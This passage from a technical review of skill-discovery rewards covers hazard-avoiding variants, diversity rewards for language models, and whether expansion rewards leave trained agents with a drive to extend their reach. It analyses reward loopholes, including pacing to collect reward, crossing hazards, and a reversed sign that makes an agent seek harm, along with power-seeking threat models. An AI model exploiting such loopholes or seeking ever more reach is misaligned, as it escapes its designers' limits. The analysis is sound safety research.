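The agent then stays where it is forever. If it chooses TEST with probability p, the entropy of its discounted state distribution is:

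H = h(γ) + γ · h((1 + p)/2)

Here h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. The second term is therefore largest at p = 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always tests has an entropy of 0.06 nats, one that tests half the time has 0.61, and one that never tests has 0.74. Every optimal policy moves to a random state and stays there, and anyone guessing the test's result from the agent's record will be wrong half the time.

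Both kinds of agent visit two states in a single run. The one that never tests scores higher only because its final state varies from run to run, while testing always leads to the same state in any given world. The conflict also depends on the agent being unable to leave its final state. If it could move freely between A and B, it could test first and then divide its time evenly, so entropy would no longer penalize testing, though it wouldn't give the agent a reason to test either.

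The DIAYN example has two skills, a starting state and three actions. READ leads to one of two reading states, depending on which world is real. Each of the other two actions leads to its own state, the same one in both worlds. The agent again stays in the state it reaches, though it can keep choosing actions there.

The objective is the mutual information between skill and state plus a weight α times the entropy of the actions, so its maximum is log 2 + α log 3. With DIAYN's usual weight of 0.1, that is 0.80. The agent can reach this maximum only if its two skills never end in the same state. In either world READ leads to one state, so at most one skill can use it, and the agent reads the fact in at most half of its runs. If both skills always read, an observer can't tell them apart, and the score falls to 0.11.

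A pair of skills can also get the optimal score without using READ. By the same reasoning, with ten skills and enough states to keep them all apart, at most one skill could use READ, so the agent would learn the fact in at most a tenth of its runs.

Viteri and colleagues designed these tiny worlds to expose the conflict, and they also identify rewards that avoid it. One is an undiscounted reward for the total information the agent gains about which world is real. This reward always favours a strictly better-informed policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some initial probability.

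Viteri and colleagues state that their results concern optimal policies, not the data an agent gathers while learning. An agent that tries both actions over many training episodes will see where TEST leads, even if its final policy never takes that action. How the agent can use this information later depends on whether the designer keeps the stored experience, a world model trained on it (as Rajeswar and colleagues did), or only the finished policy.

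## Keeping skills out of unsafe states

An agent rewarded for spreading out can earn reward by reaching a ditch, or by falling over in one skill and not in another. The rewards in DIAYN and METRA don't mark any states as harmful, so a designer has to add that information. Restricting the input of DIAYN's discriminator to the robot's centre of mass adds a little, because it selects which variables matter, but it doesn't specify which of their values are dangerous.

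### What agents do when nothing marks a hazard

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with METRA and found that it mostly learned to roll, which could damage a real robot. METRA rewards travel regardless of how the robot moves. In a second test, they labeled the left half of an open floor hazardous and the right half safe, and METRA's skills covered both. The researchers mention pitfalls as a motive for their work, but the hazardous half was ordinary floor, so this test shows only that skills enter a forbidden area.

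Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, used a circular room with four hazardous patches. The agent starts in the centre and observes only its own position. Skills trained with LSD, the distance reward that METRA developed further, crossed the whole room, patches included. The researchers then trained a controller to reach random goals outside the patches by choosing a skill at every step. The controller received no information about the hazards. These are averages over nine runs:

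| Skills from | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD, their own method | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

SMERL first learns to do well on a given reward and then looks for varied ways of doing so. DIAYN's skills reached the fewest goals and had the highest cost, so an agent that reaches few goals isn't necessarily safe. The two DIAYN figures are equal by coincidence.

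Suppose cells 51 to 60 of the corridor, just past the door, are hazardous and cells 61 to 100 are harmless. With no restriction, METRA's outward skill earns the most reward by crossing the hazard and walking on to cell 100.

### A constraint with a learned cost estimate

URSA, which trained a real four-legged robot, uses a constraint. The designer writes the rule for what is unsafe, and the program learns to predict when a skill will break it:

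1. The designer defines a cost for each state that is zero or negative only in safe states. For forward walking, the cost is 0.7 minus a score for how upright the robot is.
2. A network called the cost critic learns to predict the total discounted cost of following a given skill from a given state.
3. The policy maximises its usual reward and tries to match its target skill, subject to the predicted total being zero or less.
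4. A multiplier between 0 and 1 sets how much the constraint counts. At 1, the policy trains only to lower the cost. As the multiplier falls, the policy returns to its target skill and its reward.

URSA adds only safe behaviours to its repertoire of targets, so the robot keeps exploring but practises only variations on those behaviours. URSA still stores unsafe experience and trains its world model on it.

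The cost formula determines how strict the constraint is. If the upright score is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on the ground, standing has a cost of −0.3 per step and lying down has a cost of 0.7. The robot could then spend up to 30% of its discounted time on the ground and still satisfy the constraint. In a second experiment, which involved tracking target speeds, Grillotti and colleagues used a cost that is never negative, so time spent safely can't make up for time spent unsafely.

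URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of DayDreamer and DOMiNiC, which learn far fewer skills. But the experiments didn't include URSA without the constraint, so they don't measure how much the constraint reduces variety.

### Videos that weight the distance

It is hard to write a formula for "run, but don't roll". DoDont, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses example videos instead:

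1. Collect a few videos of wanted behaviour and a few of unwanted behaviour, usually four of each.
2. Train a classifier on pairs of consecutive frames, with the target 1 for wanted videos and 0 for unwanted ones.
3. Freeze the classifier.
4. Train METRA as usual, but multiply the policy's reward by the classifier's output p:

r = p(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If a running step and a rolling step both move φ by 1 in the label's direction, and the classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1, those are their rewards. Kim and colleagues first put the classifier's output p into METRA's limit on φ, but the agent then got no useful signal until φ had trained for a while. Multiplying the reward by p gave the agent a useful signal from the start of training.

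When videos of running showed the desired behaviour, the four-legged robot ran upright. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only some, and covered more ground than the robot trained with METRA, which rolled. The restriction increased coverage here because running is a better way to travel than rolling.

In the test with the hazardous half, DoDont's skills mostly stayed on the safe side, but a version of METRA with hand-written weights (1 on the safe side, 0 on the other) did even better. DoDont beat the hand-written approach when a simulated cheetah had to run without flipping. A hand-written reward for running minus a penalty for flipping failed at this task, probably because running sometimes triggered the penalty. Videos are therefore most useful for behaviour that is hard to define, and less useful for zones that a designer could draw on a map.

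The videos of unwanted behaviour sped up learning. When Kim and colleagues kept the weight from falling below 0.5, the robot took much longer to learn to run. DoDont also needs videos of good behaviour. For the running robots, the researchers made these by training a separate agent on the task reward for more than two million steps, so DoDont was generalising a task that another agent had already learned.

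The formula may have a loophole. In the hazard test, the wanted videos showed rightward movement and the unwanted ones leftward movement, so the classifier could learn direction instead of place. Suppose it gives steps to the right a weight of 1 and steps to the left a weight of 0. An outward skill that reaches a wall could then pace back and forth, earning 1 for each step right and losing nothing for each step left. Under METRA's reward, the rewards for the two steps cancel. Kim and colleagues report no such pacing, and a steady run earns more on an open floor, but pacing could appear in a confined space.

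### Human preferences, and a reversed sign

Hussonnois and colleagues gather guidance while the agent trains. Their method, HaSD, works as follows:

1. Train the skills on LSD's reward alone for a while, so that there is varied behaviour to judge.
2. Show a person two short segments of behaviour and record which one the person prefers.
3. Train a reward network so that preferred segments get higher totals. If two segments have totals of 2 and 1, the model assumes that a person would choose the first 73% of the time.
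4. Train the policy on α times this learned reward plus LSD's reward, and return to step 2 for several sessions.

The number α sets how much weight HaSD gives to the preferences. In the circular room, HaSD cut the safety cost by 44% compared with LSD, and the share of goals it reached was one percentage point lower. Coverage fell as α rose. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills matched the preferences no better than LSD's did.

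In most of these experiments, a program stated the preferences in place of a person. It preferred segments that went far from the start and avoided the hazards, so the preferences rewarded travel. With three of the robots in a harder simulator, LSD alone barely learned to move, and HaSD depended mostly on the preference reward. HaSD's range there is therefore little evidence of whether a skill-discovery reward can be kept within limits. The researchers also trained a reward network on 1,400 of their own comparisons, which took an hour to collect, and got similar but noisier results.

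They warn that α must never be negative. They found that a negative value can lead to skills "contrary to human value", though they give no measurements. Suppose that in the corridor the learned reward is −1 in each hazardous cell and 0 elsewhere, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. With α = 0.2, the outward skill's best choice is to walk to cell 100, which earns 97. With α = −0.2, that walk earns 101, but stopping in cell 60, the last hazardous cell, earns 249. The agent would cross the hazard in the first case and stay in it in the second, although people gave the same answers, so feedback about what to avoid can also train an agent to seek it out.

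Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version, α-HaSD, that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the balance after training. They trained it on five values from 0 to 1, and it did not work well outside that range. Entering a negative number into the finished policy therefore probably wouldn't produce reliably harmful skills, and someone would have to train with a negative α to get them. But at 0, which is within the range, the skills cross the hazards much as LSD's do. The finished policy still contains the unrestricted skills, and a user can bring them back by setting α to 0.

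### Labels in place of comparisons

Comparisons are inefficient when people want several kinds of behaviour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask the person to label a segment with the behaviour it shows, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. If half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest divide evenly among the wanted kinds, a label identifies a wanted behaviour half the time, however many kinds there are. By their analysis, a comparison about one chosen kind is informative 11% of the time with four kinds and 3% of the time with sixteen.

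Their method, SRSD, trains a network to predict these labels. Part of each skill's input z specifies the kind of behaviour it should show, and the skill gets more reward when the network predicts that kind from its behaviour. SRSD adds this reward to one for exploring and another for keeping skills distinct, and raises its weight from 0 to 1 as labels come in. In a flat room with 2 to 16 target sectors, SRSD's skills covered the sectors fairly evenly, while HaSD's coverage became noticeably worse once there were four or more.

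SRSD had no hazard test, and its single "irrelevant" class groups dangerous behaviour with merely useless behaviour. The wanted behaviours were the benchmark's own tasks. The cheetah and the hopper learned backflips, whereas Kim and colleagues had trained their cheetah to avoid flipping, among other behaviours. The behaviours such a method excludes depend on who labels them and for what purpose.

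*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler labels and trains no extra network. During training, a person marks segments as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). METRA's φ already places states that are few steps apart close together, so COLLIE estimates how desirable any other state is from its distances in φ to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples. The estimate, w(s), is an average of 0, 1 and 2 that gives more weight to the labels of nearer examples, and it multiplies METRA's reward. A state at distance 0.5 from the nearest bad example, 2 from the nearest neutral one and 4 from the nearest good one has a w of 0.23.

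Because φ can change by at most 1 per step, the weight can't drop sharply between a safe state and a hazard beside it. When a labelled bad state is one step from a labelled good one, with no neutral example near, the basic formula gives them weights of 0.54 and 1.46, so stepping into the bad state reduces the reward only to about a third. An unlabelled state also takes on the value of its nearest labelled neighbour. If cell 50 is labelled good and nothing past the door is labelled, the hazard in cell 51 starts with a weight close to 2, the maximum. COLLIE reduces this problem by choosing segments for labelling that are far from those already labelled. Luan and colleagues report that their skills avoid hazards and help with later tasks nearly as much as skills trained with ideal guidance.

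### Starting from reference motions

With a complicated body, most possible movement is useless even when it isn't dangerous. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, trained METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions, and its arms, legs and torso jerked about independently. Their own method, RGSD, describes the wanted behaviour in advance:

1. Take 20 recorded motions of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching.
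2. Train an encoder that gives all the states of one motion the same direction on a sphere, and different motions different directions.
3. Train a policy with DIAYN's reward, starting with this encoder as the discriminator. A skill earns more when the state's direction matches its label.
4. In some episodes, use a recorded motion's direction as the label, so that the policy learns to imitate it. In the others, draw a random direction, so that it learns something in between.

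Every episode starts from a state in one of the recordings. The program lets the encoder change during discovery but keeps it close to the original. Rho and colleagues report that the humanoid imitated the motions and found variations on them, such as different ways of running.

RGSD also ends an episode when the humanoid falls, which cuts off any reward the skill would have earned afterwards. The METRA humanoid trained under the same rule and still jerked about, so ending episodes at a fall doesn't by itself produce useful movement. The RGSD experiments included no hazardous places, and a recording of running doesn't show where it is safe to run.

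### Whether the outward push stays inside the permitted region

These methods leave the push to spread in place and change which states count, or how much they count. URSA removes unsafe behaviour from its targets, DoDont and COLLIE reduce the reward for moving through unwanted states, HaSD adds a price for them, and SRSD and RGSD pay for resemblance to something people have chosen. It would be natural to conclude that the agent keeps expanding inside a fence, but the corridor shows that only some of these changes make a fence. Here each rule is applied to METRA's outward skill, without discounting:

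| Rule for cells 51 to 60 | Stop at cell 50 | Walk to cell 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 49 | 99 |
| Weight of 0, as in DoDont | 49 | 89 |
| Price of 1 per step with α = 0.2, as in HaSD | 49 | 97 |
| Constraint on a cost that is never negative | 49 | Forbidden |

With a weight of zero, the agent neither gains nor loses reward inside the hazard, so crossing is worthwhile whenever there is rewarded ground beyond it. At a discount factor of 0.99, crossing still adds 18 to the outward skill's reward. A penalty can deter the agent, but in this corridor α would have to exceed 5. The constraint does stop the agent from crossing, though the agent then also gives up the 40 harmless cells on the far side. If safe steps had a cost of −0.3 and hazardous ones 0.7, as in URSA's forward-walking experiment, 24 safe steps would cancel the ten hazardous ones and the skill could cross.

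The hazard tests are consistent with this. HaSD's agents reached nearly as many goals as LSD's but had more than half of LSD's safety cost. They therefore entered the hazard patches less often or stayed in them for less time, but didn't avoid them entirely. In DoDont's test, there was no safe ground beyond the hazardous half, so agents gained nothing by crossing it and the test couldn't show the weakness of a zero weight.

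Low safety costs can also be misleading, because an agent can get them by barely moving. In DoDont's hazard test, SMERL and a similar method, DGPO, stayed on the safe side largely by standing still. Robots that LSD failed to teach to move also had low costs. A low cost is evidence that a method restricted where the agent went only if a measure of coverage shows that the agent was still spreading out.

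### Who has to know the hazards, and when

Only URSA needs a complete definition of what is unsafe before training starts. Its cost formula covers posture, for example, but not the edge of the training area, so a person had to bring the robot back whenever it left. Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning the safety limits from data in future work. DoDont needs example videos instead, but its classifier is frozen before the skills train, so it may give a high weight to a hazard that resembles none of the unwanted videos. RGSD needs a list of wanted motions but no list of hazards.

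HaSD, SRSD and COLLIE need no list of hazards because people give feedback on what the agent does. But people can only give feedback on behaviour that has already happened, so the agent usually has to enter a hazard before anyone can mark it. This is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

The timing of the feedback also limits these methods. In the settings Hussonnois and colleagues list for HaSD in the circular room, the last of ten feedback sessions comes about 138,000 steps into a run of a million. If the agent first reaches a region after that, the reward network has to extrapolate from earlier feedback to score it. Such late discoveries are to be expected, because the reward is meant to keep the agent spreading.

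## Using skill discovery on a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat it as a reinforcement-learning agent, its state is the question plus everything it has written so far, its action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. Each token makes the text longer, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. A reward for visiting states evenly would achieve little, because almost every state is new. Skill discovery still makes sense, because an observer can try to guess the skill label from the answer.

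*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the skill label in the prompt, so a question that begins "Strategy 3 |" gets an answer from skill 3. The number means nothing to the model until training gives it a meaning. The method adapts CSF, a robot-learning method by team members Zheng and Eysenbach, to text.

### Why training on checkable answers narrows them

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve a model's mathematics or programming. They train the model on questions whose answers a program can check, usually giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

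A user who can check answers can ask several times and keep one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%. If all five attempts give the same answer, pass@5 stays at 50%.

After RLVR, a model's attempts tend to be alike, although the reward doesn't require this. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) gives the best policy when training also penalises distance from the starting model:

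best probability of an answer ∝ starting probability · e^(reward/β)

β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of giving one correct solution and a 10% chance of giving another. With a small β, these become nearly 75% and 25%, so the first solution is still three times as likely as the second.

Training departs from this optimum because the model learns from samples. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a solution with a small early lead appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it appear even more often. A solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples, and training can't reinforce a solution the model hasn't sampled.

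Aiming for accuracy on a single attempt can also make a model's answers less varied. In an example by Shah and colleagues, a model believes the answer is Yes with 70% probability and No with 30%. Yes is the best single answer, but if the model gets two attempts, a second Yes adds nothing, while answering Yes once and No once is certain to include the right answer.

To measure the narrowing, d'Aliberti and colleagues wrote problems with many valid solutions and a program that identifies which one a model has given. After RLVR, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B gave less varied correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. Seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, on a scale where an even split between two solutions counts as 2, although some problems had as many as 355 solutions. On one set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was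 right all 1,024 times, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The researchers didn't train the hosted models, so these figures don't establish that RLVR made those models' answers less varied.

### How UpSkill rewards different answers

UpSkill gives a higher reward to tokens that are more likely under the active label than under the others:

r = sum over tokens of log [ p(token | z) / average over all labels z′ of p(token | z′) ]

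Each probability also depends on the question and the text so far. Suppose there are five labels, and a token has a probability of 0.8 under the active label and 0.05 under each of the other four. The average is 0.2, so its reward is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. A token that is equally likely under every label has a reward of zero.

This has the same form as the DADS reward, with the next token in place of the next state. DADS needs a separate model to estimate the probabilities, but a language model already computes them for every possible next token. UpSkill can therefore run the language model with each label and calculate the average exactly.

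Shah and colleagues describe the reward as an estimate of the mutual information between label and answer, but the reward can be much larger than the mutual information. With five labels, the mutual information is at most log 5 = 1.61 nats. The reward can reach 1.61 on each token, because it weights all labels equally even after the earlier text has revealed the active one. In one of the Qwen runs, the reward averaged about 8 over the last 100 training steps.

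The total reward for an answer is:

correctness − β · (distance from the starting model) + α · r

With α = 1, the single token in the example earns more reward than a correct answer, which may be why some runs went wrong. Shah and colleagues found that in a common failure, the labels settled on different kinds of gibberish, and accuracy rarely recovered afterward.

One training step goes like this:

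1. Draw a batch of questions.
2. For each question, draw one of the five labels with equal probability and generate a group of answers with it.
3. Check each answer and compute its total reward.
4. Update the model with GRPO.

After training, the user asks the question once with each label.

### Solving a problem within five attempts

Shah and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and tested them on another 500. They trained only a small set of added weights, set β to zero, and compared UpSkill with GRPO on correctness alone. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by the run with the highest pass@5 for each method:

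| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | None | 53.4 | 86.0 |
| | Correctness only | 58.5 | 89.8 |
| | UpSkill | 64.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | None | 77.0 | 90.4 |
| | Correctness only | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| | UpSkill | 78.0 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen, 1.5B | None | 31.2 | 70.4 |
| | Correctness only | 36.2 | 75.6 |
| | UpSkill | 20.4 | 60.6 |

UpSkill succeeded most clearly with Qwen, which solved 16 more problems within five attempts than after training on correctness alone. Llama solved four more, and its pass@1 was 6.2 points lower. The claim that UpSkill preserves pass@1 holds for Llama only in comparison with the untrained model. The selection of runs also somewhat favors the method, since the researchers left out runs in which training had visibly failed and evaluated only one of four UpSkill settings for Llama.

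Training Qwen on the mutual-information reward alone, without using correct answers, raised pass@5 to 91.2%, more than training on correctness did. The researchers had to stop this run before it collapsed. Pass@1 also rose, from 53.4% to 61.6%, so the reward probably changed more than the variety of answers.

The gains didn't carry over to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Qwen trained with UpSkill did no better on pass@5 than Qwen trained on correctness, and Llama trained with UpSkill scored 68.3%, below the untrained model's 72.6%.

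In a smaller experiment, a tiny model received three digits and had to write an expression, such as a sum or product, that used two of them and equaled the third. When trained on correctness alone, it scored 79.3% with either one attempt or five. With UpSkill, it scored 39.0% with one attempt and 89.7% with five. Preserving diversity helped in this puzzle, but UpSkill wasn't the best way to do it, since training on correctness with a modest penalty for straying from the starting model scored 90.8% and 94.0% without any skill reward.

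### What the skills look like

The puzzle skills were real strategies. Different labels preferred different operators, and one attempted only division and remainders with large digits.

On the word problems, the labels' answers differed mostly in style. In one Llama model, label 1 produced chaotic, self-referential answers that were right 54.6% of the time. Label 2 gave clean step-by-step solutions (75.2% correct), label 3 began by repeating the problem (79.2%), label 4 was long-winded (76.4%), and label 5 (72.2%) resembled label 2. Some labels in a Qwen model produced answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax.

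Shah and colleagues show two Qwen answers to a question about how much laundry three people do. One divides 400 by 4 to find one person's share, and the other solves 4D = 400. The remaining steps are the same. Like a robot's poses, the two answers are easy to tell apart, but they contain the same mathematics.

Rewarding differences in meaning instead of wording often destabilised training. Using ten or twenty labels instead of five did not improve pass@k, perhaps because many of these problems allow only one or two broad approaches.

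### The link between variety and success

Shah and colleagues also prove a connection between mutual information and pass@k. Let a be the starting model's chance of solving a question and a_z its chance under label z. Asking once with each of k labels gives at least one correct answer with probability 1 − Π(1 − a_z). They assume that the answers pooled across labels have the same distribution as the starting model's answers, so the a_z average to a.

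When the labels' average success rate equals the starting model's, unequal rates across labels raise the chance of at least one success. For example, if the starting model succeeds 50% of the time and two labels succeed 90% and 10% of the time, asking once with each label gives at least one success 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two attempts by the starting model. This closes 64% of the gap between 75% and 100%.

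Mutual information comes in through another assumption, that a label whose answers differ more from the starting model's must also differ more in its chance of success. The constant η sets the minimum strength of this relationship. If I is the mutual information between label and answer, the theorem is:

1 − e^(−C₁η²I²) ≤ share of the gap closed ≤ 1 − e^(−C₂I)

C₁ depends on k, and C₂ depends on k and on the best label's chance of success. When the labels all produce the same answers, I is zero and so is the gain. If there are five labels, the best one succeeds half the time, and I = 0.1 nats, the labels can close at most 39% of the gap.

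The upper bound is more useful than the lower bound because it means that a large gain requires labels that produce different answers. The lower bound depends on an assumption about η, which fails if a label makes the model answer in Spanish but leaves it right as often as before. That label adds to the mutual information without improving pass@k. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the word-problem runs in the table, because they had no penalty to keep the labels' combined answers near the starting model's.

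### Other rewards for varied answers

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains without skill labels. Its method, DARLING, samples several answers to a question and uses a trained classifier to judge which ones mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two each use a different one, the first two have a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1.

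UpSkill adds its diversity reward to correctness. DARLING instead multiplies its diversity score by the answer's quality, so a wrong answer in mathematics gets no reward, however unusual it is. On four sets of competition problems, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 26.9% on pass@1 after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO. Its pass@128 scores were 61.0% and 53.4%. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points on pass@1 and 10.2 on pass@128.

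The measure of diversity still matters. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-token sequences that appear in no other answer, the model often switched languages or wrote about how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. UpSkill's Qwen skills had also switched languages.

Other work rewards rarity, much as count-based exploration does for states. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives bonuses for final answers that the model has seldom produced. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested several diversity rewards and found that these helped mostly on particular kinds of problem. They got better results by storing one example of each correct solution and training on all of them equally. With a half-billion-parameter model, this raised pass@8 by 90% over a GRPO variant and gave 1.9 times as many effective solutions.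 But they note that the method can preserve only solutions the model has already found.

A reward for variety may not be necessary. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training only on questions for which none of the sampled answers was correct raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

None of this work describes a deployed model, and I found no developer document reporting the use of such a reward in one. I have not yet checked system cards and technical reports, where such a report would most likely appear.

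### Different answers and distant places

Suppose a language model controls the corridor agent by writing "left", "right" or "stay" at each step, and UpSkill trains it with five labels. The average reward is at most 1.05 per move, which the model reaches by always writing "right" for two labels, "left" for two and "stay" for one. This maximum is the same whether the door is open or shut, because the reward compares words and, unlike DIAYN's, ignores where they take the agent. Repeatedly writing "right" at a shut door therefore earns as much as walking through an open one.

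A reward for reach has to measure how the environment responds to the agent. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) do this for web applications by rewarding a step with 1 if it makes the application run any code it hasn't run before, and 0 otherwise. If each corridor cell had its own code, opening the door would add 50 to the total, as it does for METRA's outward skill.

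Tian and colleagues trained an agent by imitation instead of training it directly on this reward. They had a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications and kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code. They then trained JAMEL, an agent with 9 billion parameters, to imitate the recorded actions. JAMEL has a memory that compresses each past step into a short list of numbers. In ten unfamiliar applications, with 50 steps in each, it ran new code on 20.7 steps on average. Two other open agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with its full history and screenshots, averaged 20.9.

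Of these results, this one comes closest to an agent extending its reach. But Tian and colleagues don't report a version trained on the same recordings without the novelty signal, so JAMEL's advantage could come largely from its memory or from imitating a capable model.

*ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did use reinforcement learning, to train an agent that operates a computer desktop. The agent receives more reward when the screen changes, when later screens differ from earlier ones, and when a world model predicts the new screen badly. An agent could collect the reward for change repeatedly by opening and closing the same window, whereas Tian and colleagues reward each code only once. *GUI agent* (2026) criticises ScreenExplorer because, after several rounds of training, it performed only about as well as an untrained state-of-the-art model.

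Software agents that discover skills entirely on their own were still rare in early 2026, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents. Most systems depended on a curriculum, demonstrations or an explicit reward from their designers. Tian and colleagues leave to future work whether exploring an application first would help an agent follow a user's instructions there.

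## Judging whether the trained agent would go on expanding

Suppose a developer trains an agent on one of these rewards, switches the reward off and puts the agent to work somewhere else. Someone who worries about the reward might argue as follows:

1. The reward pays for added reach, so a policy that gets further earns more.
2. Training finds policies that earn this extra reward.
3. The tendency carries over, so the finished agent also expands in places it has never seen.

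If all three premises hold, the reward has trained a lasting drive to expand. The evidence for the third is the thinnest.

### Whether the reward pays for more reach

The first premise is true of only some rewards. In the corridor, opening the door adds 50 to METRA's reward for its outward skill and raises the maximum state entropy by 0.69 nats. It adds nothing to DIAYN's reward with ten labels, which already reaches its maximum of log 10 with the door closed.

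Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can read DIAYN's objective as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills. But the same ceiling applies whether ten skills lead to ten neighbouring cells or to ten different cities, so the objective doesn't reward ever more control.

Even the distance rewards count only movement within an episode. METRA's outward skill starts each episode in cell 1 and gets the same reward for the same walk, with nothing extra for keeping territory from one episode to the next.

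### Whether training finds it

DIAYN's skills stalled near the start of a maze, while METRA's moved robots across open floors. However, *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* reports that METRA and CSF, which both use distance rewards, failed to learn meaningful skills for a simulated dog with 226 state dimensions and 38 action dimensions.

The paper traces part of the problem to old data. METRA stores each episode with the label that produced it and trains on it many times. Meanwhile φ and the policy keep changing, so a label that once sent the robot north may now send it east, and the network then learns the wrong direction for that label from the old episode.

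The paper's own method, GenDa, relabels each stored episode with the robot's direction of travel, as measured by the current φ. It also pushes the new labels apart, since φ could otherwise satisfy the objective by giving every episode the same direction. In four training runs with these changes, the robot dog learned to travel.

The reward for travel was essentially the same before and after the fix. So an agent can fail to spread because of its learning procedure, and a better procedure can solve the problem. A disappointing result on the second premise is therefore weak evidence about what the same reward will produce a year later.

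### What is left when the reward stops

After training, the network's weights no longer change. It takes in a state and a skill label and outputs a probability for each action. The discriminator and the reward are no longer needed, and without them the agent gets no signal that it has reached new states. Any further expansion has to come from the fixed mapping from states and labels to actions.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, warns against confusing the function that training rewards with any functions a system learns to optimise internally. The warning applies to METRA in the corridor, where a network can earn the full reward by following the rule "step right", without representing distance or territory.

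Suppose the door stays locked throughout training, and someone props it open afterwards. Three finished skills would probably behave differently:

- A DIAYN skill that learned to stop in cell 7 still stops in cell 7.
- METRA's outward skill walks to cell 50. During training, pushing at the door and standing still both earned zero there, so the bonus for random actions would leave it doing each about half the time. It now gets through after about two tries. In cell 51 it receives a cell number it has never seen, and nothing in its training determines whether it goes on, stops or turns back.
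- METRA's outward skill without access to the cell number steps right everywhere. Cell 51 looks the same as cell 20, so it walks to cell 100.

The second and third skills had the same reward and covered the same 50 cells in training, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by measuring coverage at the end of training.

This reasoning applies only if training has stopped. In Shafiullah and Pinto's environment where blocks disappeared around the ant, new skills used the gaps that opened later, but those skills were still being trained on the reward. If a developer keeps training an agent after deployment, the first two premises are enough to cause concern.

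### Skills moved to new places

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from the GenDa paper, which tested a robot that METRA had always trained from one starting point. When the only change was to start the robot on another part of the floor, the same label produced different paths.

The researchers next froze the skills and trained a controller to pick skill labels that would get the robot to a goal. The robot started where it had in training in the easier version, and in a random place in the harder one.

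| Robot | Skills from | Goals reached, usual start | Goals reached, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | CSF | 35% | 8% |
| Humanoid | METRA | 52% | 4% |
| Humanoid | GenDa | 83% | 68% |
| Quadruped | CSF | 50% | 1% |
| Quadruped | METRA | 81% | 4% |
| Quadruped | GenDa | 78% | 35% |

A random start also makes control harder, because the controller has to relate two changing positions without extra training. But the controllers for GenDa's skills had the same difficulty and lost much less performance. This evidence suggests that METRA trained robots to travel from a particular place rather than to travel in general.

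GenDa's second change explains the difference. METRA's φ mostly records where the robot is. GenDa trains another encoder to keep whatever φ leaves out, such as joint positions, and gives the policy only that information. The policy therefore receives the position of its legs but little information about its location, like the corridor skill that isn't given its cell number.

In a test with camera images, researchers measured reach directly. They trained a quadruped and then changed the colours of the floor. With the extra encoder, its coverage score fell from 331 to 268 on floors of one colour and to 206 on unfamiliar colour gradients. Without the encoder, the score fell from 335 to 137 and 78. The two agents had covered almost the same amount in training, but on floors of one colour the agent with the encoder kept 81% of its coverage score and the other kept 41%.

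*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) tested skills in mazes whose walls differed from those in training. The researchers started from HILP, which uses METRA's form of reward but learns from recorded data. They trained HILP's skills on one maze, froze them, and then trained a controller to reach goals. With a simulated ant in a large maze, HILP's skills reached 71.7% of goals for new tasks in the familiar layout and 44.9% in unfamiliar layouts.

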